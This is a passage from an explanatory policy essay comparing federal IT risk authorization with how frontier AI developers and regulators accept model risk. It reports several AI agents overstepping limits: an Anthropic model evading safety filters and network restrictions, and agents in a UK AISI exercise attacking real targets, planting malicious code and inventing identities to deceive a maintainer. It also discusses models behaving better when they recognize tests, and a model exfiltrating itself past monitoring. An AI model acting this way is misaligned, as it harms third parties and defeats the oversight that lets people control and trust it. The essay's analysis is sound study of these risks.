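Government officials, unlike the pharmacy, can argue that the public accepts risks through its elected representatives and can vote them out if they choose badly. Citizens elect Congress and the president, Congress sets the rules for protecting data, and appointed officials make decisions within those rules. NIST quotes a presidential order stating that the executive branch runs its technology "on behalf of the American people". Officials could not ask 300 million people to approve each decision, and refusing every risk would harm the public too, for example by delaying improvements to the systems that pay people's benefits.

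This is a good argument for risks that the law allows officials to take. But the laws that give officials their authority also limit it. FISMA, for example, requires them to protect data in proportion to the possible harm, and winning an election does not make the protection proportionate. If Borges is right that nobody independent was monitoring the copy, its protection does not seem proportionate to a catastrophic impact.

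In the Social Security lawsuit, the government made a related argument that the plaintiffs, who did not object when ordinary SSA employees saw their records, could not be harmed when DOGE employees at the agency saw the same records. The Fourth Circuit majority answered with the example of a psychiatrist who gives a patient's private journal to the office janitor without permission. The patient had agreed to let only the psychiatrist read it. The court was deciding only whether the plaintiffs could sue, so it assumed they were right that the DOGE team lacked legal authority. Still, the example shows why letting an agency hold information does not mean agreeing to everything its officials might do with it.

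Voters also can't judge a decision they don't know about. The public learned of the July authorization six weeks later, and only because Borges reported it. Many people in the Numident, including children and many immigrants, can't vote. Others may suffer identity theft years later, after the officials who accepted the risk have left.

Agencies have good reason to keep some details secret, because a public list of unrepaired weaknesses would help attackers. But an agency could send the full acceptance to its inspector general and to Congress, and publish only the number of people affected, the worst harm its assessors foresee, the name of the signatory and the date the acceptance ends. Congress could also require a second signature from outside the agency when assessors call the possible harm catastrophic. That would delay some urgent projects, so it would need an exception for emergencies.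 The Times found nothing in Borges's documents to explain why DOGE wanted the Numident copy or why it was urgent.

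## Who signs off the risks of frontier AI models today?

When a company releases a frontier AI model, its own executives decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most of the people who would suffer from a mistake have no part in the decision. The same model can write software, explain a diagnosis and plan a chemistry experiment, so its developer can't list its uses in advance the way the owner of a fishing permit site can. Legislators identify frontier models by the computation used to train them. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the European Union presumes that a model poses a systemic risk above 10^25.

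A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which model risks it tests for, what safeguards those risks require and who decides on release. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve frameworks stated conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight for stopping development.

Most frameworks rely on *capability thresholds*, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is the ability to give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A capability threshold differs from a risk tolerance because it covers only part of what a FAIR analysis would estimate. It doesn't specify how many people would try to create such a threat, how often the safeguards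 would stop them or how many people would die. A developer can therefore judge the remaining risk acceptable even after its model crosses a threshold.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first safety framework in September 2023. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July sets four thresholds:

- The model significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons.
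- It can replace the scarce experts that a well-funded team would need to develop new ones.
- It has enough access, autonomy and capacity for deception that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.
- It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

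Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. If a model's effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow about 81-fold that year.

The main evidence is a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. It covers all the company's public models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks. Staff experts draft the report, and other employees criticize it. It then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans for deployment or further development.

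Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if a *marginal risk* argument plays a major role in the decision. This is the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models already create much of that danger.

A Risk Report is much like a federal authorization package. It describes the threats, test results and safeguards, estimates the remaining risk, and explains why the benefits justify it. An investigator could also identify the two people who approved it, the chief executive and the scaling officer. But the chief executive answers for revenue, and NIST bars system owners from signing because they have a similar conflict of interest. The scaling officer also interprets the policy and, with the chief executive,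 proposes changes to it, although the board must approve them after consulting the trust.

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026. The April revisions let the trust request an outside review of a Risk Report and veto the choice of reviewers. The July revision requires that at least 200 employees receive the full report, instead of everyone with regular clearance. Other cleared staff receive a version with minimal redactions.

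Unless the trust asks for an outside review, the policy requires one only when the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and the public version omits so much that readers couldn't judge the conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They receive the report within a week of the board receiving it and have 30 days to comment, so the two executives will normally have decided before the review arrives.

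The trust did not request a review for the August 2026 Risk Report, as the newsletter writer thezvi (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report*. A separate review, about once a year, checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were sound.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It dropped that language when it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Many people had understood the commitment as an unconditional promise to pause, but it always had exceptions, as the governance researchers Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The 2023 version allowed an exception in an extreme emergency. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a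 threshold without equivalent protection. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* also let the company rely on interim measures until the required safeguards were ready.

Anthropic now commits to delaying a model past the automated research threshold in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
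- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

In other situations it remains free to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so.

Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose the ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this, and add that the old policy discouraged honesty because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. But they also think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because doing so no longer means breaking a public pledge, which would have damaged its reputation. They think other companies may also use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

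The marginal risk argument also changes the executives' decision from whether the total risk is acceptable to how much risk their own model adds. The head of CMS could not have justified launching HealthCare.gov by showing that private insurers had worse websites, but this argument lets a developer justify a release on similar grounds. If ten companies each conclude that their own model adds little risk, all ten will go ahead even if the combined risk is unacceptable. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge when it thinks its models pose significant risks in absolute terms.

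The rewrite also dropped a threshold that Anthropic was finding hard to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that its Claude Opus 4.6 model could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold and kept only the higher one, which concerns doubling the pace of progress. It also removed a commitment that, once a model crossed the lower threshold, the company would make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels.

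There are reasonable arguments for the higher threshold, and the new Risk Reports may contain much of the same analysis. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a limit was changed to improve its design or because a model was about to reach it.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has two frameworks. One, the Preparedness Framework, is the company's own policy. Under the April 2025 version, a Safety Advisory Group of employees makes recommendations, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, which includes accepting any residual risk. The board can reverse the decision. That decision-maker is the closest equivalent among AI developers to a federal authorizing official, although a federal authorizing official cannot delegate the acceptance of risk.

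OpenAI's policy has two thresholds. A model rated *High* could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, and OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards sufficiently minimize those risks. A model rated *Critical* could create a threat with no ready precedent, so OpenAI requires safeguards even during development.

The second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, explains how the company meets its legal duties. It covers severe harm, which includes any single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI sorts models into three tiers for each of three risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of human control. It has no tiers yet for harmful manipulation. It thinks monitoring models after release may address that risk better than testing them beforehand.

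Before deployment, OpenAI writes a justification for accepting the remaining risk and lists foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold. These conditions serve the same purpose as the events that trigger an early review of an ATO. If the risk is too high, OpenAI must add safeguards or withhold the model. The framework defines severe harm but doesn't set the probability at which the risk of such harm becomes unacceptable.

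OpenAI is more cautious about what it doesn't know than FedRAMP was with Microsoft's GCC High. It has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it had no direct evidence that they had but couldn't rule it out. It also treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find ways to get more out of the model.

Outside checks are mostly optional. OpenAI "may" consult independent experts about a deployment. The board of its Irish subsidiary oversees these risks for the purposes of EU law. For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the written assessment, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month.

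Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *critical capability levels*, the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in each of the main ways the company has identified. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the first level for weapons, which concerns the "additional expected harm at severe scale" that a model would cause compared with a world without generative AI. A FAIR analysis estimates expected harm, so this wording is closer to a statement of risk than most thresholds. An internal governance body must find the company's safety argument adequate before general release, but the framework does not name one official who accepts the risk.

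### Two decisions about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity under its own rules, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical, its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity. Two days later it began releasing Astra, first to selected organizations. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

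The release did not in itself break OpenAI's policy, because a Critical rating requires safeguards but does not forbid deployment. OpenAI accepted the risk that somebody would get around the refusals, steal the model or misuse privileged access. Similarly, an official granting an ATO can limit who uses a system and what it can do if the full version would be too dangerous. In FAIR's terms, the refusals make an attempt at misuse less likely to succeed, but they don't reduce the damage if one does.

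The main difference from an ATO is that one company rated the danger, designed the restrictions, judged them sufficient and stood to earn money from the release. A federal agency also authorizes its own systems, but its inspector general can examine the decision afterwards.

OpenAI made the opposite decision about the next version. In late September, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Restricting access to hacking functions would not solve that problem, because a model can exceed its instructions while doing an ordinary task for an honest user.

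The decision shows that a developer can refuse a release even when it has a planned date, which the officials responsible for HealthCare.gov did not do. It is weaker evidence about the procedure, because the advisory group, the chief executive or concern about bad publicity after a summer of security incidents could have led to the refusal. Shelving a public release also doesn't determine how the company uses the model internally. OpenAI's governance framework covers internal use only for the risk that a model circumvents human oversight, and only in some cases.

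### "Very low" and "low"

Anthropic states its conclusions in words. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published with the model on 24 July, rates the alignment risk, the risk that the model itself will pursue harmful aims, as "very low". Anthropic reached this rating partly because Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk it had already rated very low, and because tests revealed no new concerning tendencies. It also concluded that the model's ability to act covertly gave it no reason to be less confident than before.

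Anthropic had also monitored Opus 5's work inside the company. In fewer than 0.01 percent of the monitored outputs, the model tried to get around safety filters or network restrictions or, more rarely, to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic judged that it was trying to finish the user's task, not to pursue an aim of its own. At that rate, 100 million outputs could contain up to 10,000 such attempts.

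The rating had also been rising. In its report on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models" and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* quotes the fuller wording for Opus 5 as "very low, but higher than for models released before Mythos Preview." In the August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, also received a "low" rating.

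These are written acceptance statements, because Anthropic publishes them to explain why it went ahead. Like "high risk" in the HealthCare.gov authorization, they give no probability or amount of harm, so a reader can't tell whether the risk rose by half or a hundredfold when the rating changed from "very low" to "low". The policy also doesn't specify the rating at which Anthropic would refuse to release a model.

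The weighing of benefits is also hard to check. The first Risk Report, from February 2026, has several pages on the benefits of Anthropic operating at the frontier, such as making safety practices practical and informing the world about AI. The overall risk assessment and the comparison with benefits together take up less than one page. These benefits come from the company's existence, so they would count in favor of almost any release. The Internal Revenue Service's authorization template is just as short, but an official using it decides on one system with a specific purpose.

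METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed that report's section on automated research and found a weak point. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic based its conclusion of very low risk primarily on a survey of 16 employees, because its models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. The policy did not require an outside review, and without METR's the public would have had less reason to question the rating.

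A rating also depends on controls that may not be working. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic through its human feedback platforms, where contractors chat with models to help improve them. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, so the exposure was smaller than if the filters had been off for the public. But the February Risk Report came out while the filters were off on these platforms. OPM's inspector general found unpatched servers by scanning them. The people who sign off a developer's risks likewise need someone to test whether a safeguard covers all the traffic it should.

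### What the law adds

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their most capable models. They can sign a voluntary Code of Practice to show how they comply. The code calls for a *systemic risk acceptance determination*, in which the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable before proceeding. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* quotes the code's requirement that developers define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

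The code thus replaces tacit acceptance of risk with a written decision, as OMB does for federal systems. But each developer still defines its own acceptable level of risk within the code's requirements. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the developers and receives their model reports, so a public body can examine their reasoning, but it does not sign off on the risk.

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers to publish a framework that explains their thresholds, and to comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law covers only the promises in the framework that a developer designates for it. OpenAI uses its governance framework and Anthropic uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so breaking a promise in either company's voluntary policy does not automatically violate the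 law. Developers can also amend their frameworks if they publish the change and their reasons within 30 days. California requires no routine outside audit, but developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.

State authorities will enforce New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Williams and Freund note that it also builds on developers' own safety frameworks. Illinois has enacted an audit requirement that begins in 2028. The value of these audits will depend on whether auditors may question a developer's judgment or only check that the developer followed its own plan. Most federal audits do only the latter.

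The White House accord of 29 September 2026 provides for an external auditor sooner. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would risk embarrassment but no penalty. None of these measures requires a public official to approve a model before release, although some proposals would.

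### When a federal agency uses a model

An agency that builds an AI model into a system needs an ATO for that system, as it would for any other. Suppose the fishing permit site adds a chatbot that runs on a commercial model. The assessor can check who may log in, whether the site encrypts and records conversations, and whether the chatbot can reach applicants' bank details. The authorizing official accepts the risk that remains after those controls. Even if every security control works as intended, the chatbot could still give a boat owner the wrong dates for the fishing season, and the owner could be fined for relying on them.

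In August 2025, NIST proposed a set of *control overlays* for AI, which adapt the standard controls to particular kinds of systems. It planned separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single AI agents, groups of agents and model developers. They deal with attacks that ordinary baselines don't describe well, such as a document with hidden instructions that a model then follows. An overlay can also limit what an agent can access, which reduces the damage from bad behavior, but the official can't use it to estimate how often the model will give false answers or take steps nobody asked for.

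OMB's memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, covers more of this behavior. It applies stricter rules to *high-impact* uses, where an AI system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before deployment, assess its likely effects, monitor it, and provide for human oversight and appeals. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing. The stricter rules would apply to a model that decides disability claims, but probably not to a chatbot that only explains fishing rules.

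Both processes cover only the agency's own use of the model. An official could correctly find the permit chatbot safe even if the same model could help another customer design a weapon. The model can also change after the official signs, because FedRAMP's 2026 rules often let a cloud provider add a model to an approved AI service and tell agencies afterwards.

The table compares these arrangements with the main elements of an ATO.

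| | Who accepts the risk | Who sets the limit | What prompts a new decision | Who checks from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal ATO | One named federal official | The agency, within OMB's mandatory rules | An end date, or continuous monitoring and trigger events | Inspector general, GAO, Congress |
| Anthropic's policy | Chief executive and scaling officer; also the board and trust if marginal risk plays a major role | Anthropic | A Risk Report every three to six months, or a significantly more capable model | Annual review of procedure; review of substance in narrow cases or if the trust asks |
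| OpenAI's frameworks | Chief executive or a delegate | OpenAI | Conditions listed in the written justification; six-monthly check for the most capable models | Experts whom OpenAI chooses to consult |
| EU Code of Practice | The developer | The developer, using measurable tiers | Evidence that undermines the earlier justification | AI Office |
| California SB 53 | The developer | The developer, in its published framework | Annual review of the framework | Attorney general; no routine audit |
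| White House accord | The developer | The developer | No binding trigger | External auditor, on a voluntary basis |
| OMB rules for high-impact AI | The agency that uses the system | The agency, within OMB's minimum practices | Continuous monitoring | Inspector general, GAO, Congress |

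## Can the risk of a frontier AI model be measured well enough to accept?

To replace a rating such as "very low" with a number, an analyst would need the same estimates as the pharmacy's analyst: how often someone attempts the harm, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a success costs. The available evidence depends on whether a person or the model would cause the harm. In *misuse*, a person uses the model to do damage, such as breaking into a hospital's network. In *misalignment*, the model itself takes harmful action that nobody asked for.

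| FAIR factor | Misuse by people | Harmful action by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of attempts | Partial records of past attacks | A few tests and incidents; any task could be an opportunity |
| Chance of success | Records of past break-ins; tests of safeguards | Simulations, which may not resemble real use |
| Size of loss | Insurance claims and incident reports for cyberattacks; almost nothing for weapons of mass destruction | Almost nothing |

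Criminals were attacking companies long before they had AI, so an analyst can start from past attacks and estimate how much a model adds to the risk. But even the records of these attacks are limited. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) points out that attackers publish little, mostly about their successes, and that victims often keep quiet to protect their reputations.

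Misalignment has no comparable history, and it would be unsafe to let models cause real disasters to measure how often they happen, so researchers simulate them. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) gave each of 13 models a risk score and found a strong correlation (0.84) between the scores and how often the models failed in 20 simulated scenarios. Such a score may help a developer rank its models, but it doesn't provide a real-world failure rate, because the correlation would be the same if every model failed a thousand times less often in real use than in the simulations.

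### From a risk tolerance to a test score

Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, propose starting with the harm rather than with a capability threshold. Their method has four main steps:

1. Set a risk tolerance that combines a probability with a severity, such as a 1 percent chance per year of $500 million in damage.
2. Describe how a model could lead to that damage, and estimate the probability of each stage.
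3. Choose two things to measure. A *key risk indicator* tracks the danger, usually through the model's score on a test. A *key control indicator* tracks the strength of the safeguards, for example through the number of successful jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) each month.
4. Work out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of danger, and put development on hold if they are not strong enough.

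In the framework's fictional example, a model reaches 60 percent on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges. The developer must then secure the model against theft to a specified level to keep the risk within the tolerance in step 1.

Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and safeguard strength) determine the third. Suppose analysts estimate that a model without safeguards would create a 5 percent annual chance of the $500 million loss. To meet the 1 percent tolerance, the safeguards must prevent four out of five such losses. If a more capable model raised the unprotected chance to 20 percent, they would have to prevent 19 out of 20. Safeguards that are adequate for one model may therefore be too weak for its successor.

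The 5 percent is hard to determine. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts about what a test score implies for real attacks, but they acknowledge that this link is still hard to make. The method is even weaker for misalignment. Once a model is capable of causing serious harm, they want the developer to show affirmatively that it won't. They found that nobody had demonstrated a way to do this with high confidence as of early 2025, so a developer would have no good control indicator to measure.

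### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

In December 2025 Murray and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the framework, published estimates for nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains the general method. Each model multiplies four factors:

Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

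This is close to FAIR, but it splits threat event frequency into the number of groups and the number of attempts each makes. Suppose 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs $500,000. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI increased the number of groups by 10 percent, attempts per group by 20 percent, the success rate by half and the damage per success by 10 percent, the expected loss would rise to about $44 million. Errors multiply in the same way. If all four estimates were twice their true values, the estimated loss would be 16 times the true loss.

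The researchers first estimated losses without AI, using data from police, government agencies, security companies and the press. They divided each attack into stages from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and assumed an attacker must complete every stage. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from Cybench or from BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws.

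These estimates came from a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and then revise their answers. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. A full set of answers for one kind of attack would have required 50 estimates from each expert, so the human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. A Monte Carlo simulation combined the estimates.

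The risk models estimated that the AI available in October 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine cases. None of the four factors consistently accounted for most of the increase. Estimated losses from phishing rose the most, but neither set of test tasks measures how well an AI model can deceive people, so that result depends on a language model's inferences from hacking challenges.

In the other two cases, espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the expected loss. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts' view that AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. These experts also gave narrower ranges than the original estimates, which removed some of the most expensive outcomes and so lowered the average.

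The choice between human and simulated experts also affected the risk estimate for ransomware against small companies, the one case that both groups estimated. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 percent lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts'. Nobody can yet say which group was closer, because no record of actual losses separates the effect of AI from other causes.

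Even accurate results would not measure the residual risk of a developer's AI model. The researchers assumed that attackers could fully use the AI's dangerous abilities, and they left out improvements in victims' defenses. They justify the first assumption by noting that determined attackers can usually get around safeguards, and they suggest later adding the probability of doing so as another factor. Until someone estimates that probability, the risk models describe only the risk before the developer applies its controls. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

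### Borrowing from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate the chance of accidents that have happened too few times to calculate a rate. They work forward from an initial failure to its possible consequences, and backward from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to general-purpose AI. It provides a workbook in which an assessor examines how a model's abilities could lead to harm, estimates the risks, and combines the estimates in a report card.

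Suppose an assessor is estimating the chance that a model will copy itself out of its developer's network in the next year. The assessor gives a 1 percent chance that the model tries, a 10 percent chance that the access controls fail, and a 10 percent chance that monitoring misses the attempt. If the two safeguards fail independently, the chance that the model gets out undetected is 1 in 10,000. If any model capable of defeating the access controls could also evade the monitoring, it is 1 in 1,000. To set this out as an event tree, the assessor has to state which assumption the estimate uses, but the tree doesn't show whether that assumption is true.

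Nuclear engineers have records of how often pumps and valves have failed, but AI assessors have no such records for any of the three probabilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes risk modeling for frontier AI as nascent. It says that experts may have to supply the missing values where historical data is sparse, but that researchers have not explored the limits of doing this for AI.

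### What a clean test can establish

Testing can replace some of these opinions with measurements. If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

This value is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. For example, *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a program that turned written descriptions into engineering models in 604 cases with no final failures. The exact upper bound is 0.495 percent, and the shortcut (3/604) gives 0.497 percent.

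A clean test record is good evidence against common failures. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a failure that happens once in 200 trials would have only a 0.7 percent chance of never appearing in 1,000. But a failure that happens once in a million trials would have a 99.9 percent chance of never appearing, so 1,000 clean trials are almost no evidence against it. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the upper bound on the failure rate to one in a million.

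Even a failure rate of one in a million may be too high for a popular model. If 1.2 billion people each made one request a week, that rate would allow 1,200 failures a week. To be 95 percent confident of no more than one expected failure a week, testers would need 3.6 billion trials without a failure, three times the number of requests the public makes in a week. Aviation has a similar problem. Campos and colleagues cite the US limit of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which would take about 3 billion accident-free hours to demonstrate through flight testing alone.

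The trials also have to be independent and representative, and every failure has to be detected. If an automated grader misses half the failures, the true upper bound is twice as high. If testers retrain the model after finding a harmful answer and then repeat the same prompts, a clean result is weak evidence of how the model will respond to prompts they haven't tried.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learned more from fewer prompts by estimating each prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer, instead of recording only whether it did. A prompt that a model refuses 999 times in 1,000 will probably look safe if a tester tries it once. They used the pattern among the ten prompts with the highest chances to forecast how likely the most dangerous prompt in a much larger set would be to produce a harmful answer.

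In tests that used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the correct value. Such forecasts could warn a developer of a problem before release. But a factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin for deciding whether a risk is below a fixed limit, and the method assumes that the test prompts resemble those the public will use.

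When a dangerous task has several stages, testers often start an AI agent at each stage in turn, because it rarely gets through the whole task. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that fails all ten trials at each of four stages, and calculates how many further attempts it could make before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, these results support at least 169 attempts, with 97.5 percent confidence. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support only 10.

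### Attackers who adapt and models that notice

The 3/*n* bound assumes that users pick their prompts at random, but an attacker keeps trying until one works. If one prompt in a million gets past the safeguards, an attacker who uses software to try 3 million has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one that works. The attacker can then reuse that prompt and share it, and the safeguards could fail nearly 100 percent of the time when someone uses it.

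Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who do not adapt in this way. Ziosi and colleagues add that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. In these cases, a test can underestimate the danger even if the testers record every result correctly.

A misaligned model may also be able to recognize tests and behave better in them. Suppose a model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99 percent of tests. In 10,000 tests, it would have about a 90 percent chance of a clean record. The developer would then calculate an upper bound of 0.03 percent on the rate of misbehavior, less than a third of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would correct the estimate only slowly. The developer would do better to make tests harder to distinguish from real work, or to monitor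 the model in use.

The bound from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues holds only if the agent is never more likely to succeed in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test itself can't check this. It isn't enough for this to hold on average, because success at one stage can make success at the next more likely. If an agent has a 10 percent chance of passing each of two stages, its chance of passing both is 1 percent if the stages are independent, but 10 percent if success at both depends on the same hidden condition.

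Copies of one model also share its flaws. An average of 1,200 failures a week could mean a steady 1,200, or none for months and then a very large number after some event triggers the same flaw in every copy.

### Ten runs out of 122

In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its *Incident Report*, a rare count of harmful actions that AI agents took outside a simulation. AISI staff had run a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

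Ten runs out of 122 is 8 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 4.5 to 14.4 percent. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence of safety. Even if all five models had the same failure rate, 44 runs without a failure would leave an upper bound of almost 7 percent on that rate.

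The runs were also not independent, because later agents found and used public messages, accounts and files that one agent had left. If the linked runs provided only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval would widen to roughly 3.6 to 17.8 percent.

The 8 percent is therefore a rough estimate of how often agents misbehaved in this exercise, not in public use. AISI had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and given the agents open access to the internet. In some runs, faulty instructions led an agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its limits. All these conditions probably raised the rate, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI is also unsure when the agents understood their targets were real. An agent that believed it was in a simulation might have been more careful in ordinary work, but AISI can't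 yet say how much more.

Failure rates can also be hard to compare because they use different units. Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01 percent of monitored outputs. That is about 800 times lower than AISI's result, but AISI counted whole runs, in which an agent works through many steps. If a run contained 1,000 outputs and each had an independent 0.01 percent chance of such an attempt, almost 10 percent of runs would include at least one. Anyone asked to accept a failure rate should know whether it applies to an answer, a task or a year of use.

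The incident gives even less information about the other two FAIR factors, which are how often such attempts would succeed and how much loss a successful one would cause. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, and the most serious attempts failed. But the 19 actions it recorded belonged to a few connected efforts, and AISI says the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. This is too little evidence to estimate either factor.

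### Are rough numbers better than words?

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which verbal ratings do not. In their own study, human and simulated experts' estimates of the increase in ransomware risk could differ more than tenfold, which nobody would have noticed if both had called the increase "high". Stating a number can also make it clear when a claim goes beyond its evidence. After 10,000 tests without a failure, a developer can call failure "very unlikely", but it can't claim to have ruled out a failure rate of one in 100,000.

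Managers may treat a rough estimate as a measurement. As at Swisscom, people with an interest in the decision may also push for a convenient value, and an outsider would struggle to prove them wrong with so little data. Suppose analysts put the annual chance of a catastrophe at between 0.1 and 5 percent, and the tolerance is 1 percent. Reporting only a best guess of 0.7 percent would make the risk look acceptable. Reporting the full range would show that the analysts don't know whether the risk is within the tolerance, which is more useful than the best guess or the word "low".

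Like the pharmacy's estimates, these numbers are more useful for choosing between safeguards than for deciding whether to accept a small chance of disaster. Current estimates of the risk of a biological attack, or of a model escaping human control, are too uncertain to justify accepting that risk on their own. The person deciding would have to rely more on measures that limit the damage if the estimate is wrong, such as restricting who can use the model and which systems it can reach.

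## Would an authorization regime for frontier AI work?

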